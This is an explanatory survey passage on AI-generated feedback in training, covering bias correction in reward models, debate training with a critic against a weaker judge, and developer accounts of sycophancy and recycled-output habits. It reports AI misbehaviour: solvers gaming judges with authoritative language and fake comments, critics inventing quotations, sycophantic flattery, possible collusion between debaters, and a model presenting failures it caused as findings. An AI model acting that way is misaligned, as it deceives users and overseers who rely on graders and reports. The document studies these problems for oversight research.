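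The correction reduced both biases and, in three of the models, a preference for answers in certain positions. Removing all three directions lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question, length had almost no influence on the reward, and the chosen answers were right 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%.

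The method did not work for sycophancy. On questions that the reward models could answer correctly, they still favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could reduce this only with side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The models' weak preferences for the writing styles of particular language models were also hard to correct this way. These exceptions are worrying because training with such a reward model could keep reinforcing a policy's style and its agreement with users. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected models, so it is unclear how much the correction would slow a bias over several rounds.

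### Adding judgements from outside the loop

Labels from outside can in principle correct a bias that nobody has identified. The most direct test would vary the share of true labels across several rounds of training while tracking an unprompted bias. None of these experiments did this, though some included outside feedback in simpler settings.

In the translation study, Xu and colleagues replaced the models' self-criticism with feedback from a program that had a reference translation. The program identified the location, type and severity of each error but did not give the correct words. Over five revisions, the scores were much less inflated than with self-criticism, and the translations improved. On the sentence about diabetic mice, the human score for GPT-4's translation went from −11 to −2 and then −1. GPT-4 could therefore produce a better translation when shown where its errors were.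 However, the feedback depended on a correct translation, and developers lack correct answers for the tasks where they most need help.

Judgements from another model helped less consistently. Ye and colleagues added 1,000 gradings by GPT-4.1 to the medical training data, which raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's score from 0.354 to 0.380 but lowered Qwen3-32B's. Before training, the 8B model's gradings agreed with physicians' at a macro-F1 of 0.627, compared with 0.670 for the 32B model and 0.709 for GPT-4.1, so the smaller model had more to learn from GPT-4.1. The researchers suspect that the larger model already graded well enough, and that learning to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts interfered with learning to answer.

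Fresh labels can also limit gains in quality when a bias accompanies good answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that relabelling new outputs over five rounds eventually slowed the growth of a planted bias, but quality then improved less as well.

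## Training models by debate against a weaker judge

True labels are scarce, so some researchers try to make the judge harder to exploit while the policy trains. In debate training, a critic argues against each answer before the judge scores it. Most earlier debate experiments tested whether debate helps a judge reach the right verdict. Debate training uses the verdict as a reward, with the aim of producing a policy that answers correctly when no critic or judge is present.

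### Why training is a harder test

When researchers test a judge on finished debates, its mistakes don't affect later debates. In training they do, because the policy is rewarded for whatever the judge accepts. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of ordinary answers but accepts almost anything written in one style. If only one answer in 10,000 has that style, a test on ordinary answers will probably miss the problem. But once the policy produces a few of these answers, training will make them more common.

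A good score on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites studies in which judges that reason before deciding did better on such benchmarks than other model judges. But it also describes a trained policy whose answers misrepresented the user's request in ways that favoured those answers. GPT-4.1, as the judge, tended to accept these misrepresentations.

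### Training debaters to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. An attempt in 2023 had found no significant gain. The 2024 study used the reading task in which only the debaters see the story, and assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Training favoured speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's side.

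The judge was four points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate transcripts. Consultants also became more persuasive with training, winning 50% of sessions instead of 36%, but they did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants seemed to quote fewer. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, which had apparently learned, in part, what worked on the training judge.

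Most of the benefit of debate came from the judge reading arguments for both answers, and rebuttals added little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% with debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The experiment trained models only to defend answers they had been given.

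### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy to find answers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used competition-style mathematics problems and a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. As the solver, the policy reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
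2. As the critic, the same policy reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It gives eight separate verdicts. If six accept the answer, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy in both roles. The judge never changes.

The team compared this method with plain RLAIF, which leaves out the critic, and with training in which an answer key determines the reward. In this method and plain RLAIF, they used the key only to measure results. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

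### Measuring whether verdicts still follow the truth

To detect reward hacking, the DeepMind team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts and TN the number it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For yes-or-no verdicts, the MCC equals the ordinary correlation ρ, which determines how many true labels a judge can save.

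For illustration, suppose that a policy gets 700 of 1,000 problems right both early and late in training, but learns to make the judge more lenient:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 650 | 690 |
| Right answers rejected | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 250 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 200 | 50 |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 74% |
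| MCC | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The reward rises although the policy has not improved. The judge's accuracy also falls, but 74% may still seem high enough, so the MCC is a better indicator of the problem.

### Reaching a peak and staying there

With plain RLAIF, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and the policy's accuracy rose and then declined. The solver had learned to write for the judge, using authoritative language, unjustified shortcuts and comments written as if by another participant. By 30% of the way through training, such comments appeared about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

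On held-out problems, accuracy peaked at 72.63% with plain RLAIF, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with the answer key. Taking plain RLAIF as the baseline and the answer key as the ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The improvement is only about two points, and the share of the gap recovered is imprecise because the gap is narrow. That share would fall to 23% at the lower end of the 95% interval for debate (73.69%). The ceiling also comes from a single training run. The researchers warn that their analysis treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

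They consider it more important that debate stayed at its peak. Finding the peak of plain RLAIF requires the answer key. A developer without one would see only a rising reward, would not know when to stop, and might release a policy that had become much worse. Comparing the two peaks gives plain RLAIF an advantage, because it assumes the developer stops at the best moment.

Exploits may also carry over to new problems more easily than skills do. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy trained with the answer key did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was smaller for the policy trained against the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy that can fool the judge on a few problems could learn from them to fool it everywhere.

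Part of debate's advantage could come from slower training. To keep the two roles stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critiques were useless. An equally slow run of plain RLAIF would show how much the slower training contributed. Still, two other changes made plain RLAIF worse. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered the peak.

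### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The DeepMind team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could now hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on what the two roles told it. The MCC fell faster than with the normal judge, but it declined less with a critique than without one, and least when the solver could also reply to the critique. The policy's accuracy was likewise lowest without a critique and highest with the solver's reply. With that reply, training against the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training against the normal judge with a critique alone. Adding the reply did not help with the normal judge, because its verdicts already stayed reliable without it.

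In the transcripts, the critic often bluffed the weakened judge by inventing quotations or claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. With a rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, which suggests how the rebuttal helped. But the solver also used its extra turn for emphatic language and accusations, which was not what the researchers had hoped to see.

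### Why critiques needed a word limit

In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards long arguments. The critic also had an advantage because it replied to a finished solution, while the solver had to write something that would withstand any critique. If the critic nearly always wins, right and wrong answers both earn the solver close to zero, so the reward no longer distinguishes between them.

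The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised longer critiques. The three limits worked about equally well, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error.

Even with a limit, the critic did not reliably give honest advice. In most runs, its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely later, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its complaints were about steps the solver had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In a post about the work, the DeepMind team compares the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. The team accepts this because developers would deploy only the solver's first answer. It is less comfortable with the capital letters and talk of catastrophic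 flaws in the actual critiques, because a limit that controls such tactics may also suppress substantive criticism.

Another remedy is to check the critic's claims. In *RLAC* (2026), the critic predicts one requirement that an output will fail, and an external validator tests whether the output fails it. The critic cannot win by making false claims, but the method only works where a validator can check the requirement.

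### Better answers from worse verdicts

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which had a mixed result. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker judge. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques that led it to reject correct work.

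These two results can occur together because the solver can still learn as long as right answers get more reward on average than wrong ones, as with randomly flipped rewards. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of answers are right, the judge's accuracy has fallen from 84% to 43%. But right answers still get six times as much reward on average as wrong ones, although the gap between the acceptance rates has halved, from 50 percentage points to 25.

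A developer who wanted only a better policy might tolerate this. But the judge would be useless for checking the policy's work, and its falling approval would wrongly suggest that the policy was getting worse.

Wells and colleagues used an easier set of problems, on which their policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, was already close to its best possible score. The DeepMind researchers believe the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to give it room to improve. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why the judge held up in only one of them, though the DeepMind runs without a word limit failed in much the same way.

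### Adding a critic and optimising it

Training runs are expensive, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by selecting from many samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model acted as the judge, giving the probability that each solution was right. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the solution the judge scored highest out of several, and the critic submitted the most damaging of several critiques. Choosing from a larger number imitates stronger training, and the number of solutions can vary separately from the number of critiques. The main experiments covered 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

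Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on programming. Adding an ordinary critic generally made solutions more accurate, and on programming and proofs it reduced the harm from exploiting the judge. On programming and puzzles, debate helped more than giving the solver more room to think, but on proofs it helped less. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques instead of using an ordinary one made no detectable difference overall.

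Better critiques did help on some programming questions, mostly when the critic found an input on which the program failed. One question was to find the average number of random moves along a tree's edges needed to visit every point. For a small tree, a centre with two neighbours, the answer is 5, but the program gave 6. In one critique, the critic worked through this case, also got 6, and found no error. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In another, the critic miscalculated the answer as 4 but correctly concluded that the program was wrong, which brought the judge's estimate down to zero.

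A follow-up analysis suggests that much of the benefit may come from using several critiques rather than from opposition. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. Several critiques may give the judge more chances to notice a mistake.

This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiments, in which early runs with a fixed critic did no better than plain RLAIF, and sometimes worse, but the two methods put different amounts of pressure on the critic. Selecting from a handful of a solver's attempts gives the solver little chance to adapt to the critic, whereas a solver that trains against the same critic for a long time may learn to get past it. Selection on one question at a time also cannot show an exploit spreading to other questions. Arcadia Alignment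 does not rule out small benefits from optimising the critic, which it says might appear on harder questions or with a more strongly optimised solver.

### Why a critic with the same weights can help

In the DeepMind experiment, the solver and critic were the same model, but the critic might still catch some of what the solver missed, because a model does not use all its knowledge each time it writes an answer. The model is rewarded as the solver when the judge accepts its solution and as the critic when the judge rejects it, so only the critic gains by pointing out that a step was a guess. The opposed rewards can therefore bring out knowledge that the model did not use or disclose as the solver. In a similar 2022 result from Saunders and colleagues, a model's private estimates of quality were more useful than its written critiques.

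The DeepMind team tested whether the policy could tell right solutions from wrong ones. They used the answer key to train the critic to label a fixed set of solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. This matters because Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better at this than the judge. When the team instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, the critic improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdicts too rarely, so some of what the policy could recognise did not affect the verdicts.

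When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, the rewards also overrode that instruction. The solver's accuracy started low but recovered during training to about the same peak as before, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This happened in both plain RLAIF and debate, though the judge's verdicts were again more reliable with debate. The team acknowledges that this is a mild test, because a model that acquired a harmful goal in training may be harder to change than one that was only given an instruction.

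The idea that opposed rewards explain these results is still partly a hypothesis. The researchers say they do not fully understand which exploits debate prevents or why the judge's performance stays stable. The critic might also help just by making the judge stricter about anything unusual.

### An error that both roles believe

None of this shows what happens when the policy holds the same false belief as both solver and critic. As in the earlier example of a faulty test for primes, the critic has no reason to object to the false step, and if the judge shares the belief, training will probably reinforce it. The critic still earns more if the judge rejects the answer, so it may persuade the judge with a different objection, but then the solver does not learn what was wrong.

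The experiments cannot show how common such cases are, because they report average accuracy over all problems. Debate training peaked about 2.6 points below training with the answer key, and the researchers do not know why it levelled off there. Possible reasons include shared false beliefs, the word limit and a judge that could not be persuaded. The policy and judge had similar designs and training data, which makes shared errors more likely. In mathematics, a critic can often find a mistake by redoing the calculation. Many other tasks offer no such check, so the problem may be worse there.

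A more direct test would be to ask the policy privately which solutions it believes are correct, then use the answer key to find the wrong ones among them. If the judge accepted more of these wrong solutions as training went on, debate would be reducing deliberate exploitation but leaving shared blind spots in place.

### Tasks without checkable answers

The DeepMind team hopes to use debate for what it calls fuzzy tasks, such as open-ended research, judging the quality of writing, and long pieces of work by AI agents. Even programming has fuzzy parts, since code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. Rewarding bad behaviour by mistake, such as an agent changing the tests it is supposed to pass, could make a model more willing to cut corners in general. A critic that reports such behaviour could stop training from rewarding it. People would design the rules of the debate, audit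 the results and revise the rules, instead of judging each output.

The researchers doubt that their results will carry over easily to tasks where correctness is ambiguous or a matter of judgement. In mathematics, a critic can point to a step that does not follow, but on those tasks a weak judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive or flattering. Even in mathematics, their results cover only final answers, so a solver could earn full reward for a right answer with faulty reasoning.

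Success would also be harder to measure on fuzzy tasks. For these, the team suggests training with smaller models and evaluating the results using a more powerful model that was kept out of training as a substitute for ground truth. This could reveal exploits that work only on the training judge, but it would miss errors that the stronger model shares.

People and models responded differently to debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, so a critic trained to convince a model may also fail to convince people. Debate also assumes that both sides are trying to win. The DeepMind team warns that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so it proposes starting debate training before a model is likely to do this.

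## Evidence from deployed models and their developers

The training experiments so far have used small models, planted biases or a narrow range of tasks. Developers train deployed models on a much larger scale but publish only part of what they do. Their documents confirm that models help grade other models during training. OpenAI has also explained how two unwanted behaviors arose in ChatGPT.

### Where developers say they use AI feedback

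In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution, a document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on these rankings. This continues the approach of the 2022 Constitutional AI experiments, but with a long explanation of values in place of 16 short principles. The announcement does not state what share of the rankings comes from Claude or how often people check them.

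*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a general outline of how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. These rewards reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI does not say which of these scores come from a model.

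*Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its early reasoning models using a judge model, which reads the relevant safety policy and scores the answers that the model being trained gives to safety-related requests. The same judge also helps select examples for an earlier fine-tuning stage. If it misreads a safety rule, it can let bad examples into fine-tuning and then reward the same mistake in the later stage.

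The most detailed account of self-grading comes from the 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For requests with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, Kimi K2 writes several responses and then compares them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria cover general qualities such as clarity, while others are meant to block reward hacking, for example by forbidding the model to open with praise for the user or the question. Human annotators wrote further criteria for particular kinds of request.

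Moonshot AI keeps training the critic on tasks whose answers a program can check, so that its judgement on subjective tasks improves too. These checked answers work somewhat like anchor labels, but they come from different tasks. They can correct the critic when it accepts a wrong proof but not when it overrates a certain kind of essay, so the method depends on better judgement carrying over from checkable tasks to subjective ones. Moonshot AI also warns that the criteria may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, because they discourage the model from qualifying what it writes.

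None of these documents describes training by debate. The published debate training runs, including Google DeepMind's, were research experiments. AI critiques are in everyday use, for example in OpenAI's code reviewer, but that reviewer checks finished work.

Developers probably use more AI feedback than they describe, because AI labels are cheap and reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could read. But it is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether people or AI models graded it in training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Training against either a model judge or human graders with a checklist could produce this behaviour.

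### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second explanation on 2 May, it said that it had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary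 reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, while user feedback scores it 0.5 higher. If user feedback has a weight of 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06 relative to the frank one, so training discourages it. If the weight rises to 40% and both rewards stay the same, the flattering answer scores +0.08, so training encourages it. OpenAI did not publish the real weights or say whether people or models supplied the primary reward.

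OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it.

This second test shared a weakness with the training. In such comparisons, OpenAI's measures include how often people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of click. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both the training and the test. The test could confirm that training had produced more of what users rewarded, but it could not easily show that the model had become less honest as a result.

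OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, were better placed to notice the problem. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify this as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it. It therefore had to weigh a vague objection from a few experts against good results on its other tests. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

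After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is an example of a blind spot in evaluation, a term OpenAI itself used for what its tests had missed. It is not an example of a model's errors growing through AI feedback, because the main new signal in this update was feedback from users. It also shows that having judgements from outside the loop is not enough, since OpenAI had its testers' doubts but gave them less weight than the measures that shared the reward's bias.

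OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, which will help if the same problem recurs, and to take testers' impressions more seriously, which could help with problems that nobody has identified yet.

### A habit that spread through recycled outputs

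A later case more closely resembles the feedback loops in the earlier experiments. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several generations of its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not consider this especially alarming.

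The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had wanted to encourage playful language, but had not intended to favour creature words in particular.

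The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit did not stay there. As creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. Recycled outputs could then spread the habit further. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of them contain the creature words, and the model writes more such answers. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to use the words. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found an unexplained fondness for raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

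OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

Both the reward and the recycled answers probably contributed to the habit. Roe and colleagues found that planted traits mostly faded when each new model only imitated the previous one's answers, so the reward may have been the main cause, and the recycled answers may have helped the habit persist. But OpenAI did not report separating the two causes by training one version without the reward and another without the recycled answers, so GPT-5.5's increase could have come from either.

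It is also unclear from the account whether this was AI feedback in the strict sense. A model almost certainly computed the Nerdy reward, as in ordinary RLHF, but OpenAI does not say whether that model learned from human comparisons or worked from written instructions. OpenAI does disclose that it reused model-written answers as training examples, and that part of the loop would work the same way whoever had set the reward.

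### Habits that are easy to notice

People noticed both habits while using the models, because flattery bothers many users and mentions of goblins are out of place in answers about software. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, finding the cause was comparatively easy, because a program can count how often a word appears and an AI agent can compare answers with and without it. But someone has to suspect a bias before they can search for it this way.

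Users can miss even an odd habit when it is rare. If it appears in one answer in 1,000, a person who reads 20 answers a week will see it about once a year and will probably think nothing of it. A false belief is harder to notice because the answer may look normal. If a model regularly gave slightly outdated medical advice, and the judge that graded it had learned the same advice, users would have little reason to complain and the developer would have no unusual word to count.

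Developers also choose which problems to explain in public, and they have more reason to write about an amusing habit with a clear cause than about a bias that is embarrassing, unresolved or useful to competitors. These two accounts therefore show that rewards and recycled outputs can spread a habit through a widely used model, but not how often this happens. The lack of similar accounts from other developers is not evidence that their models are free of such habits.

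### Models that preferred their own work

Outside evaluators can look for biases that developers have not reported. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on work that its own staff do. In an October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee would also have to meet, and a model's score is the share of them that its work satisfies (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

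In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models, whose work people graded by hand. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

Whether such a preference is a fault depends on the quality of the work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better, and that earlier studies relied on subjective tasks, where it is seldom possible to check this. Here the human work was better by Epoch's standard, so the models were wrong to prefer their own. But that standard partly reflects house style, so a model that preferred a different style would also count as wrong.

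The model's preference may come from its general taste in charts rather than favouritism towards its own work. In the October round, Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its style. Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. A model that prefers charts with as much information as possible will draw a crowded chart and rate it above a simple one, whoever drew them. Telling these explanations apart requires more than Epoch's observation, such as a controlled study of self-preference.

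Either explanation is a problem for a developer who wants a model to check its own work. In another October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the token budget, the limit on how much a model can write, so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding would approve the report.

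Epoch's staff caught the mistake because they graded the work themselves. Hong and colleagues note that work at the 65% level can still be useful, but that a person has to find and fix each error. Epoch has partly automated only one of the tasks it originally included, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.
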